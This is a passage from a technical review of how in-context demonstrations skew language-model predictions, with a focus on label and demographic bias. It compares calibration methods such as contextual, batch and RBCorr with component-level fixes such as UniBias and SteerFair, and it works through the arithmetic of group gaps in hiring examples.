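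Vlontzos and colleagues tested their predictions on ridge regression and on TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict outcomes from labelled tables. They measured how much replacing the cue changed a prediction and divided this by the change from replacing the relevant signal. Across settings, this ratio correlated with ρ*_S*/ρ*_C* at 0.997 for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN. More examples increased the relative influence of whichever signal was already stronger. For ridge regression, going from 16 to 512 examples raised the ratio from 2.0 to 3.5 where the cue was stronger and lowered it from 1.1 to 0.8 where the cue was weaker.

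Breaking the correlation reduced reliance on the cue much more than adding data did. The researchers paired each example with a copy that had the same outcome but a cue value from another site, and TabPFN's ratio, which measures reliance on the cue, fell from 5.8 to 0.07. However, its error at new sites was slightly higher with the copies than without them. For the job applicants, the same method would mean adding a copy of each demonstration with the gender changed and the label unchanged.

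The proof covers only ridge regression, and Vlontzos and colleagues accept that it might not hold for a nonlinear learner. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained transformers that largely avoid relying on spurious cues. The models had to tell water birds from land birds in photographs whose background usually matched the bird. With conventional training, the demonstrations and the query shared this correlation, and the models relied on the background. The researchers then kept the correlation in the demonstrations but drew the queries equally from all four combinations of bird and background. On a version of the task with a very prominent background cue, the new models did far better on the photographs where bird and background didn't match. These models didn't handle misleading cues in unfamiliar tasks, but models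 trained on many different tasks did to some extent.

Whether a transformer follows a cue in its prompt therefore depends on how it learned to use prompts. Ordinary text probably resembles the conventional training, because a pattern that holds in the first half of a document usually holds in the second. If so, training on ordinary text does little to teach language models that a correlation in the demonstrations might not apply to the query.

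### Where models hold demographic information

A stereotype can affect the answer only if the model represents the group somewhere. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for this representation in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the model made the patient female 98% of the time, although women make up about 64% of US cases.

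They took the output of a feed-forward layer at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it into the same layer at the name of the disease. The probability of a male patient rose most when they patched layer 18, in the middle of the model. The patch did not reverse the patient's gender in descriptions of sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis at its normal strength, but at double strength every description was of a man. An even stronger patch taken from the word "prostate" also changed "she" to "he" outside medicine, in 25 of 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because".

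Race was harder to locate than gender. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 had some effect, but patching a single layer never changed the patient's race as reliably as patching layer 18 changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

Ahsan and colleagues then tested whether such information affects a prediction. They removed gendered words from the hospital notes of 1,000 patients with anxiety, inserted a representation of "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for "Female". Stating the patient's gender in words made almost the same difference, 3.6 points. The difference between Black and white patients was 8.3 points when race was inserted as a representation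 and 4.3 points when it was stated in words, though the effect of inserting it varied widely between prompts.

The experiment shows that information about gender can change the answer once it reaches the end of the prompt. It doesn't show how the model would carry that information there from the patient's notes, because the patch skips that step. The prompts also had no demonstrations, so the results concern only the stereotype route.

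### Heads that attend to stereotypes

Attention heads have to carry information from the demographic cue to the point where the model makes its prediction, and several studies have looked for heads that respond to stereotypes. An appendix to *Bias after Prompting* examines the 1,024 heads of Mistral 7B. For each head, the researchers counted how often its highest attention score fell on particular pairs of occupation and pronoun, such as "doctor" and "her". They did this for bare WinoBias sentences and for the same sentences inside a zero-shot question. The three most active heads differed by only 0.12 between the two formats, and the others hardly differed. The researchers suggest that this stability explains why biases survive prompting.

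That explanation needs more support. The sentence is the same in both formats, so heads that link pronouns to occupations should behave similarly whether or not the model is biased. The analysis also left out few-shot prompts, where demonstrations might have changed the pattern.

The largest attention differences were in layers 0 and 8, but they reflect stereotypes only weakly. In layer 0, the average was 0.116 for stereotypical pairs and 0.107 for the others. In both layers, male-dominated occupations scored higher than female-dominated ones with either pronoun. Replacing the outputs of the most biased heads with averages reduced the model's bias, so some of these heads probably contribute to it, though not necessarily in the way one would infer from their attention scores.

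Pearman and colleagues compared attention to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words in three Qwen models, with and without chain-of-thought. Clusters of heads attended more to the stereotypical words when the model gave a stereotyped answer, and more to the anti-stereotypical words when it gave the opposite answer. When the model answered "unknown", the heads' attention was roughly even. The researchers also trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict the model's answer from its hidden states. The probes usually succeeded outside the earliest layers, including in layers where the heads attended little to stereotypes.

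Both results are correlational. A head might attend to a stereotypical word because the model has already selected that answer, and a probe that predicts the answer may be detecting that choice rather than information about gender. Still, the probes succeed in so many layers that one small group of heads is unlikely to hold all the relevant information.

Removing attention heads one at a time gives more direct evidence of what they do. In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Aggarwal, Gorti and colleagues (2026) made six models choose between sacrificing a group labelled "Criminal" and sacrificing another group. For each model, they removed heads that attended strongly to the word "Criminal" and reported the one with the largest effect. Removing that head changed the probability of sacrificing the criminals by less than 2 percentage points, although that probability ranged across models from 0.8%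 to 100%.

The result resembles Gao and Gao's finding that removing the most important single reader barely changed a label prediction. But it rests on 50 scenarios, and "criminal" is not a demographic group. A probability close to 0 or 1 can also stay almost the same when its log-odds change considerably. The paper is also inconsistent about which choice is biased. In its text, a biased model spares the non-criminals, while its results count sacrificing them as bias, or the reverse, depending on how one reads "choosing" a group.

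### Could the group be part of the key?

None of these studies uses patching to trace a demographic cue from a demonstration to the prediction. Recasens and colleagues varied the demonstrations but measured only the output. Ahsan and colleagues patched the model without using demonstrations. The account below is therefore an inference from work on tasks that don't involve social groups.

In Gao and Gao's account, the key at each label token holds the class of the demonstration, and reader heads attend to the labels whose keys match the query. If the key also held the applicant's gender, Susan would draw more attention to the labels of other women. Suppose a match in gender adds *H* to a head's attention score and nothing else distinguishes the applicants. With *H* = 0.3, the two prompts about mechanics would give

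$$\frac{\text{attention on ``no''}}{\text{attention on ``yes''}} = \frac{2e^{H}}{2} \approx 1.35 \;\;\text{(gender-linked)}, \qquad \frac{e^{H}+1}{e^{H}+1} = 1 \;\;\text{(experience-based)}.$$

Storing gender would therefore push Susan towards "no" when women and men have different mixes of labels, but would do no harm when the mixes are the same. *BiasICL* found this pattern in its tests of group majority label bias. The finding is only weak support for this route, since any mechanism that learns the link between group and label would produce it.

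Gao and Gao's models could match only on features that they already represented, and Ahsan and colleagues' experiments suggest that models represent gender. But one of Gao and Gao's findings counts against matching on gender. In their prompts, a demonstration's wording mattered almost only through its class, so the keys don't seem to hold everything about a sentence. However, the class fully explained the labels in those prompts, and it is unknown what the keys would hold if gender explained the labels as well or better.

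The method that Gao and Gao used for food and animals could settle the question. A researcher would change one applicant's name from James to Maria, keep the label and the number of tokens the same, and patch only the keys at the label tokens from one prompt into the other. If this reproduced most of the change in Susan's margin, and changing James to David had little effect, gender would be part of the key. If patching the label tokens had no effect but Susan's margin still depended on the names, the information would have to reach the prediction another way, perhaps by passing from one arrow to the next.

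## How much bias can be removed by correcting the output alone?

A model's bias can sometimes be corrected without knowing which heads or layers cause it. If the bias raises one label's score by the same amount on every query, one can measure that amount and subtract it. Calibration methods do this using only the label probabilities, so they also work on any closed model that returns them.

### Contextual calibration

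Zhao and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, contextual calibration, for GPT-3. It has four steps:

1. Keep the demonstrations and replace the query with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each permitted label, rescaled so that they sum to 1.
3. For a real query after the same demonstrations, divide each label's probability by the recorded one.
4. Rescale the results to sum to 1 and choose the largest.

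Suppose a model assigns "Positive" a probability of 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real film comment. Dividing the comment's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The comment lowered the probability of "Positive" from 0.7 to 0.6, which was evidence for "Negative" but too weak to outweigh the model's bias toward "Positive".

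With two labels, dividing the probabilities is the same as subtracting a constant from the margin:

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.41 - 0.85 = -0.44 \text{ nats}.$$

If *z*(*x*) is the margin of the first label over the second on query *x*, contextual calibration predicts the first label when *z*(*x*) is greater than a reference point *c*, the margin for the content-free text. Guo and Yuan point out that the other common methods follow the same rule and differ only in how they choose *c*.

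Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's label probabilities over three content-free inputs ("N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder) and used the result to correct its output. With four demonstrations, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, accuracy fell slightly, from 95.6% to 95.3%, because there was little bias left to remove.

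The accuracy gained from calibration depends on the content-free text used to estimate the model's bias. In a test with one demonstration, accuracy on film comments was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the reference, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." None of these texts is about a film, so the differences show how rough any single estimate of the bias can be. Averaging the three standard inputs gave 79.0%.

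### Other ways to estimate the lean

"N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary, so it can't reveal a lean that comes from that vocabulary. In domain-context calibration, Fei and colleagues replace it with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. They draw as many words as an average text contains, repeat this 20 times and average the label probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} p(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{p(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{p}(y \mid C)}.$$

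In the hate speech example, the model assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 when its input was random words from tweets. With that reference, a tweet gets the label "hate" only if the model assigns "hate" a probability above 0.95 for that tweet.

On three tweet tasks with a strong lean of this kind, GPT-J's average macro-F1 with eight demonstrations was 50.8 uncorrected, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration. With no demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered the average from 56.0 to 30.9. Vocabulary accounts for only part of the difference between the methods. "N/A" is itself biased, and calibrating with it made GPT-J favour the positive class on sentiment tasks. Replacing it with one random English word improved average performance, and using more words improved it further.

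Random words also fail when the query has two parts that the model must compare. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the match between them biases the model towards "entailment". Calibration then corrects for a bias that is absent from real queries. On this task, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S fell from 81.2% to 56.9% with contextual calibration and to 65.6% with random words.

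Batch calibration takes the reference from the real queries instead. For two labels, it amounts to subtracting the average margin over a batch of *n* queries:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i).$$

Batch calibration needs no labels and no extra runs of the model, and about ten queries were enough for a strong result. Across 13 tasks, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. On the larger PaLM 2-L, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%, and batch calibration raised it to 81.1%.

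The batch average equals the lean only if the true labels are balanced. Suppose an unbiased model gives positive queries an average margin of +2 and negative ones −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 90% of the batch is negative, the batch average is −1.6. Before calibration, the model mislabels about 2% of the negative queries as positive. Subtracting −1.6 raises that share to about 34%, so the correction has created a label bias.

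Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this problem by averaging over a separate set with equal numbers of each true label. In the example above, the average over such a set would be zero, so the correction would not change the model's outputs. This method requires labelled data. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 items and found that 100 gave stable results, while larger sets helped only marginally.

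| Method | Reference point | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Margin for content-free text | None |
| Domain-context | Margin for random words from the task | Unlabelled texts |
| Batch | Average margin over the queries | About 10 unlabelled queries |
| RBCorr | Average margin over a balanced set | About 100 labelled items |

### No method wins on every task

Bhatt and Ivanova compared RBCorr with contextual and batch calibration on ten datasets. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with two demonstrations:

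| Task | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (yes/no) | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Entailment, SNLI dataset (3 labels) | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Entailment, MultiNLI dataset (3 labels) | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| Social science exam questions (4 options) | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Contextual calibration had the largest gain on one entailment dataset but lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points on all four groups of exam questions. The model showed little bias on those questions, so correcting it with a poor estimate of the bias could only reduce accuracy. Batch calibration and RBCorr changed accuracy on them by less than a point. RBCorr had a small advantage elsewhere, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it was the only one of the three methods to use labelled items.

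Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much bias a method removes. On SNLI, contextual calibration raised accuracy the most, but it barely reduced the distance between the model's answers and an even split (from 0.33 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1). RBCorr reduced that distance to 0.11 but raised accuracy less than half as much.

A correction estimated in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova transferred correction terms between datasets, between models of the same family and between prompt formats, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. About 22% of the transfers between datasets succeeded, and about 10% of those between models or prompt formats. Anyone who changes the model or rewrites the prompt therefore has to estimate the correction again.

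### Long labels

Dividing by a content-free reference can severely degrade classification when labels differ in length. When *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* applied contextual calibration to the probabilities of whole labels, Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 on a dataset of encyclopedia topics fell from 83.4 to 1.0.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a one-token label has a probability of 0.01 on content-free text and 0.1 on the query, while a four-token label has 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The query makes the short label ten times as likely and the long one 100 times as likely, so calibration picks the long one. But the long label's factor of 100 is the product of increases across four tokens, each of which became only about 3.2 times as likely.

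Normalised contextual calibration takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing. With a single content-free text *x*₀, the score of a label with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is

$$\log s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t_i \mid x, C, t_{<i})}{p(t_i \mid x_0, C, t_{<i})}.$$

The score is the average gain per token. In the example, the short label now wins by 10 to 3.2.

Across eight datasets, the method's average macro-F1 was 6.9 to 8.8 points above that of the second-best method, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 37.8 to 59.5 when it sorted banking queries into 77 types. Its score fell from 83.8 to 78.0 when it sorted news into four topics, where the demonstrations already showed every label. A user therefore has to judge in advance whether calibration will help.

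### When every query has its own demonstrations

Many systems select new demonstrations for each query, so the lean changes every time. Contextual calibration can follow these changes, but it needs three extra runs per query. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the lean from numbers that the model computes anyway. As it reads the prompt, it assigns a probability to each demonstration's label just before that label appears. The surprise of demonstration *j* is

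$$-\log p(y_j \mid x_j, \text{earlier demonstrations}).$$

If the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.1 and the label is "positive", the surprise is 2.3 nats. If the probability was 0.9, the surprise is only 0.1 nats. In tests on four tasks, a more surprising label shifted the model's bias further towards that label. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled queries, takes the sequence of surprises as input and outputs a correction for each label.

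With three demonstrations per query, surprise calibration raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Batch calibration reached 76.5% and 78.8%. Contextual calibration, repeated for each query, lowered the smaller model's average to 72.8%. Surprise calibration was best, or tied for best, in only eight of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but it has the advantage of rarely doing badly.

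The size of the surprise may matter less than the method's name suggests. On three tasks where calibration had raised the smaller model's accuracy by 4 to 10 points, Tan and colleagues gave every surprise the same size, keeping only its sign, and accuracy changed by less than a point. The signs contain only the labels and their order, so most of the gain on these tasks seems to come from learning how a sequence of labels shifts the scores. The direction of that shift needs to be learned because it differs between models. These models tended to lean away from recent labels, while the GPT-3 models of 2021 leaned toward them.

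### Wrong estimates and lost information

Subtracting a constant from the margins works only if the constant is right and the margins still rank the queries correctly. If either condition fails, the model keeps making mistakes, and accuracy alone doesn't show which condition failed.

Liu tested contextual calibration on Pythia-1B with demonstrations that all had the same label, which makes the model repeat that label. On queries whose correct answer was the label missing from the demonstrations, calibration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in an arithmetic task and from 0% to 60% in the dog-and-cat task, but accuracy stayed at 0% in a negation task. Liu attributes the remaining 40-point shortfall in the dog-and-cat task to an effect beyond ordinary label bias.

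However, the 40 points are the distance to a perfect score. With balanced demonstrations, the same model averaged only 56% on these queries, so calibration did about as well as balancing the labels. The test also covers only queries of this kind, so a correction that pushed too hard towards the missing label would look successful.

The negation result is a clearer failure, but it has two possible explanations. The estimate of the lean from "N/A" may be too low, or the margins may no longer contain any information about the query. Subtracting the average margin over a balanced set of queries could distinguish the two. Accuracy would recover if the estimate was too low, but stay near 50% if the information was gone.

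Guo and Yuan ran this kind of test on 45 combinations of model and label words. In each, the model gave nearly every query the same label even though the demonstrations were balanced. They counted a combination as repaired when its predictions were no longer so lopsided.

| Reference point | Repaired, of 45 |
|---|---|
| The same query without demonstrations | 4 |
| Content-free text | 16 |
| Random words from the task | 16 |
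| Average over the test queries | 45 |

Subtracting the average puts roughly half of the queries on each side of zero even if the margins are pure noise, so the 45 out of 45 is less informative than the 36 cases in which accuracy also recovered. In those 36, the model's output still distinguished the queries, but a nearly constant bias had hidden the difference. In eight of the other nine, no other reference point restored accuracy either, which suggests that their margins carried little information about the query. In the ninth, subtracting a different constant, obtained from content-free text, did restore accuracy.

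Calibrating with content-free text mostly failed because the model leaned less on that text than on real queries. Suppose a model leans towards "circle" by 4 nats on real queries but by only 2 nats on "N/A". Calibration removes 2 nats and leaves 2, so if the queries differ by only a nat or so, the model still answers "circle" every time. Guo and Yuan measured the ratio of the content-free lean to the real one in the 38 most severe cases. Contextual calibration worked in none of the 18 cases where the ratio was below 55%, and in four of five where it was 80% or more.

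The part of the bias that calibration misses must arise when the model processes a real query together with the demonstrations. It can grow as demonstrations are added. In LLaDA, a diffusion model, calibration kept "positive" and "negative" answers balanced with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time. The low score for the query without demonstrations is weaker evidence, because that reference includes the model's own prediction for the query, and subtracting it can remove useful information along with the bias.

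With four labels instead of two, the contrast was sharper. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration 49.

We can infer little from these results about which layers are responsible, because a constant bias could enter at any layer and subtracting it at the output would remove it equally well.

### Correcting a model while it writes

Because diffusion models write in several steps, their final answer can differ from the one that initially scores highest. Guo and Yuan therefore added the contextual correction to the label scores before each step. This repaired four of 96 conditions. The two clean repairs were in the two LLaDA models, where the share of "positive" answers fell from about 90% to 50%. The other two, in iLLaDA, were marginal, since "easy" still made up 77% of answers after the correction and "safe" rose from 0% to at most 26%.

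The figure of four in 96 makes the failure look worse than it was, because the 96 include conditions that never collapsed. A better comparison is with ordinary contextual calibration, which repaired only six of the 26 collapsed cases in the same three models. Much of the failure therefore probably comes from the poor reference point. The experiment did not use the batch average, so it is unknown whether a better estimate would work inside the loop.

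The correction also had side effects. In one healthy condition, it lowered the share of "safe" answers from 60% to 23%. In another, nearly a quarter of the answers no longer matched either label.

Calibrating a model's initial scores can't fix a bias that arises only in later steps, as the model writes its answer, which appears to happen in at least one case. With "true" and "false" as labels, the initial scores of the chat-tuned LLaDA classified 65–94% of queries correctly, depending on the number of demonstrations, yet the model wrote "true" 69–99% of the time.

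### Why a fixed correction leaves a group gap

All of these methods subtract the same amount from every query that follows the same demonstrations. That can't remove a difference between social groups. Suppose two job applications differ only in the applicant's gender, and the margin for "qualified" is 0.9 nats for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Batch calibration on this pair would subtract their average, 0.7:

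$$0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2, \qquad 0.5 - 0.7 = -0.2.$$

The difference is still 0.4 nats. Before the correction, both applicants counted as qualified. Now only the man does.

Correcting the output can remove a model's overall lean towards one label and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose the men's margins average 0.9 and the women's 0.5, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Without calibration, the model labels 82% of the men and 69% of the women qualified. Subtracting 0.7 from every margin lowers these shares to 58% and 42%. Half of all applicants now get each label, but the gap in selection rates has grown from 12 to 16 percentage points. A much larger correction would make the gap small, but only by rejecting nearly everyone. The correction moves the cut-off, and its effect on the gap depends on how many people in each group are near that cut-off.

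This argument rests on arithmetic alone, because the calibration experiments above measured accuracy and label bias but not gaps between groups. It holds for any method that adds a constant to the margin.

### Separate corrections for each group

An alternative is to subtract a different amount for each group. Subtracting 0.9 for men and 0.5 for women would give the two applicants equal margins. But the deployer would have to know every applicant's group and be allowed to use it in the decision.

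The deployer must also estimate how far the model leans for or against each group without mistaking a real difference for bias. Suppose an unbiased model gives qualified people a margin of +2 and unqualified people −2, and that 80% of the men and 50% of the women are qualified. The men's average is 1.2 and the women's is 0. Subtracting each group's average from its members' margins leaves a qualified man at 0.8 and an equally qualified woman at 2, so the correction introduces a bias that the model did not have.

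Averaging over equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people in each group avoids this error, but the amount of labelled data needed grows with the number of groups. If each group needs 100 items, two genders need 200, and two genders combined with five ethnic groups need 1,000. Even then, the estimate is still rough. With a standard deviation of 1 nat among people with the same true label, a gap of 0.4 nats estimated from 100 items per group would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 nats. The labels must also be sound, because if they record past decisions that favoured men, the reference point will carry that preference into the correction.

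A deployer can estimate the effect of the gender cue without labels by averaging the difference in margin within pairs of records that differ only in the stated gender. This estimate misses any bias that acts through other details, such as a career break or an occupation. And since demonstrations can change how a model treats each group, the deployer would have to repeat the measurement for every new prompt.

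Even an exact shift in the margin can't make up for poorer ranking in one group. In the hiring example, the true positive rate was 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women, and the false positive rate was 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women. If the margins are normally distributed with equal spread, lowering the men's margins and raising the women's by the same amount gives both groups a true positive rate of about 0.82 and a false positive rate of about 0.18. This works because the model ranks men and women equally well. If the women's false positive rate had been 0.30 to begin with, the model would have ranked women less well, and raising their true positive rate to 0.90 would have raised their false positive rate to about 0.59, compared with 0.30 for men.

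The effect of gender may also vary from query to query. Suppose the model favours men by 0.8 nats for mechanic jobs and women by 0.4 nats for nursing jobs, with equal numbers of each. The average gap is 0.2 nats in favour of men. Subtracting that average from every query's gap leaves men ahead by 0.6 nats for mechanic jobs and widens women's lead for nursing jobs from 0.4 to 0.6 nats.

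## Can label bias be removed by changing the components that cause it?

Calibration subtracts a model's bias from its final label scores. Anyone with access to the model's internals can instead look for the attention heads and feed-forward vectors that cause the bias and switch them off. Zhou and colleagues developed UniBias to do this, after finding heads in Llama-2 7B that favour the last label regardless of the query.

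### How UniBias chooses what to mask

UniBias works on one set of demonstrations at a time. It runs the prompt with a sample of queries and applies the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last token, which gives a score for every label. In the feed-forward layers, it applies the lens to the fixed vectors *v*ᵢ, whose weighted sum is the layer's output. A head or vector counts as biased if it meets three criteria:

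- Relatedness: its label scores add up to more than a threshold, so it has something to do with choosing a label.
- Bias: its scores favour some labels over others by more than a second threshold.
- Low variance: its contribution varies between queries by less than a third threshold.

For a feed-forward vector, only the weight *m*ᵢ depends on the query, so the variation is the standard deviation of that weight divided by its mean. A head can change each label's score separately. The paper's measure for heads simplifies to

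$$\frac{\sum_j \sigma_j}{\sum_j \mu_j},$$

where μ*ⱼ* and σ*ⱼ* are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score for label *j*.

Suppose one head gives "positive" a score of 3 and "negative" a score of 1 on every query. Its variation is zero, so it meets the low-variance criterion. Another head gives 3 to the right label and 1 to the wrong one. With equal numbers of both classes, each label's score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The variation is then (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5, so a strict threshold would not select this head.

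UniBias sets its thresholds by trying many combinations of values on a support set of 20 labelled items per class. For each combination, it masks the selected components by setting their contribution to zero. It then keeps the combination that gives the most even average label scores. Many combinations select the same components. On one film-review dataset, 80 combinations yielded only four different sets of feed-forward vectors. The labels are used only to balance the support set, and on balanced datasets about twice as many unlabelled items worked comparably well. After the search, the masked model runs as fast as the original.

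The printed formula for the bias criterion cannot be what the method computes. For label scores *g*₁ to *g_c* with mean μ, it reads

$$\text{Bias}(g) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} (g_j - \mu) = 0.$$

Deviations from a mean always sum to zero (for scores of 3 and 1, they are +1 and −1). Taken literally, the function would therefore always return zero, so no component could pass a positive threshold, and every combination would tie in the grid search, which uses the same function. The text describes how far the labels' scores deviate from the average, so the method presumably uses absolute or squared deviations.

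The order of the steps also matters. The formula measures bias on each query before averaging. With absolute deviations, both heads in the example would have a bias of 1, although one always favours the right label. Averaging the scores over queries first would give that head a bias of zero. Anyone reproducing the method would have to take both details from the released code.

### Results on 12 datasets

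Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias on sentiment, topics, entailment, word meaning and multiple-choice questions. They used one demonstration per class and repeated the tests with five draws of demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy. Prototypical calibration, which the earlier comparisons did not include, clusters the model's outputs and assigns a label to each cluster.

| Method | Data from the task | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
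|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | None | 67.1% | 72.5% |
| Contextual calibration | None | 68.5% | 73.1% |
| Domain-context calibration | Unlabelled texts | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Prototypical calibration | 200 items per class | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| UniBias | 20 labelled items per class | 70.5% | 75.5% |

UniBias was best or tied for best on eight of the 12 datasets with each model. Much of its lead comes from rarely reducing accuracy. It did worse than the uncorrected model in one of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, while contextual calibration and domain-context calibration each did worse in nine. Picking the best calibration method for each dataset in hindsight would have given average accuracies of 70.1% and 74.7% for the two models, close to the results for UniBias.

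The averages also depend on a few datasets. One of them, COPA, has only 100 test questions. UniBias raised the larger model's accuracy on it from 67.5% to 83.2%, which accounts for over 40% of that model's average gain.

Masking only attention heads gave the smaller model an average accuracy of 69.7%, and masking only feed-forward vectors gave 68.4%. Attention heads seem to contribute more to the improvement, which fits other evidence on how demonstrations skew predictions. UniBias also made the results steadier. Changing the examples, their order or the prompt format moved the original model's accuracy by 8 to 26 points, but the masked model's by less than 4.

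The paper lacks a comparison with random heads from the same layers. Such a control needs several random draws. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audited a similar method for social bias and found that the rate of unfair answers ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 depending on which random heads were masked, so a single random set could make almost any selection of heads look good or bad.

### Masking a constant lean amounts to calibration

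The low-variance criterion selects components whose effect calibration could largely remove without looking inside the model. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the margin *z*(*x*) is a sum of direct contributions. If a head contributes *b* nats on every query, masking it gives

$$z'(x) = z(x) - b,$$

which is the calibration rule with *b* as the reference point. (This leaves out a small change in the final rescaling.)

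Masking a head can do more than subtracting a constant at the output only through its indirect effects. Later layers use the head's output, so removing it may change how they process the query and improve the ranking of the queries, which subtracting a constant cannot do.

The experiments don't show whether such an improvement occurred. UniBias chooses its thresholds on a set with equal numbers of each label, and RBCorr estimates its correction from the same kind of set. With two to six labels per task, UniBias needs 40 to 120 items, and RBCorr needs about 100. But Zhou and colleagues compared UniBias only with contextual, domain-context and prototypical calibration. Two of these get their reference point from artificial text, which often gives a poor estimate of the lean. UniBias may have done better because of its better data rather than its changes to the model's components.

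Two more tests would distinguish these explanations. One is to calibrate the original model with the same support set. The other is to find the best cut-off for the margins before and after masking. Calibration only moves the cut-off, so if masking raises accuracy at the best cut-off, it must have improved the ranking.

Reuse across tasks is a more promising advantage. Zhou and colleagues took eight heads that UniBias often selected, including the head that attended mostly to the last demonstration, and masked them on six tasks without a new search. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. Calibration terms, by contrast, seldom transfer to a new dataset. However, the researchers seem to have chosen the heads partly from results on the same six tasks, which weakens the evidence for reuse.

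### Reweighting labels and positions

Yu and Ananiadou tried to correct twelve heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J instead of removing them. Their remedy for majority label bias strengthens what these heads copy from the rarer label. It multiplies that contribution by

$$a = 0.03 \times \frac{n_{\text{larger}}}{n_{\text{smaller}}}$$

and adds the result to the model's final vector. With four "bar" demonstrations and three "foo" ones, *a* is 0.04, so the final vector receives an extra 4% of what the heads copied from "foo".

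They report that this reduced majority label bias by 22%. The figure comes from their deletion test, which removes one demonstration of each label in turn from a balanced prompt and adds up the changes in accuracy. The right answer was always "foo", so the sum measures how much the share of "foo" answers changes. The correction lowered the sum from about 14 to 10 points in Llama-7B and from 5 to 4 in GPT-J. By the paper's calculation, these are reductions of 29% and 15%, which average 22%. On financial news, however, GPT-J's sum rose from 4 to 6 points.

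To counter recency bias, they remove position information from the twelve heads' attention. The reported 17% reduction, averaged over the two models, is in the standard deviation of accuracy across four sets of prompts with different demonstration orders. That standard deviation fell from about 31 to 24 points in Llama-7B and from about 38 to 34 in GPT-J, so both models remained extremely sensitive to order. The correction had a larger effect on the heads' attention, which varied about 40% less across orders.

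Neither percentage measures whether the corrected model became more accurate. The paper also leaves out two simple alternatives that need no access to the model's internals. A deployer can count the labels in a prompt and add a constant to the score of the rarer one, or average the predictions over several orderings of the examples.

### Steering away from a constructed bias

One can also make a model imitate a bias and record what happens inside it, instead of looking for biased components. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with SteerFair, a method for models that answer questions about images. SteerFair targets option-order bias, a preference for the answer listed first or last, rather than a bias from labelled demonstrations.

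SteerFair starts with a rule such as "always choose the first option". If a question ends in "Answer yes or no", it appends the answer "yes", and if the same question ends in "Answer no or yes", it appends "no". The true answer is irrelevant, so the questions need no labels. The method then has four steps:

1. Run many such examples through the model and record each attention head's output at the last token.
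2. For each rule, use principal component analysis to find the main direction in these outputs.
3. Make the directions for the different rules perpendicular to one another and average them into a single vector *ṽ* for each head.
4. When the model answers a real question, subtract α*ṽ* from the output of selected heads and rescale the result to its original length.

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers used 1,000 unlabelled questions for two of their datasets and 100 for the third.

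It's unclear why the second step should isolate the bias. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove what examples of the same rule have in common. The largest remaining difference could be between examples that end in "yes" and those that end in "no". The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the method needs some other way to decide which direction leads away from the bias. The paper gives no details on either point.

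The following results come from yes/no questions about the relations between objects in an image. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across option orders, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
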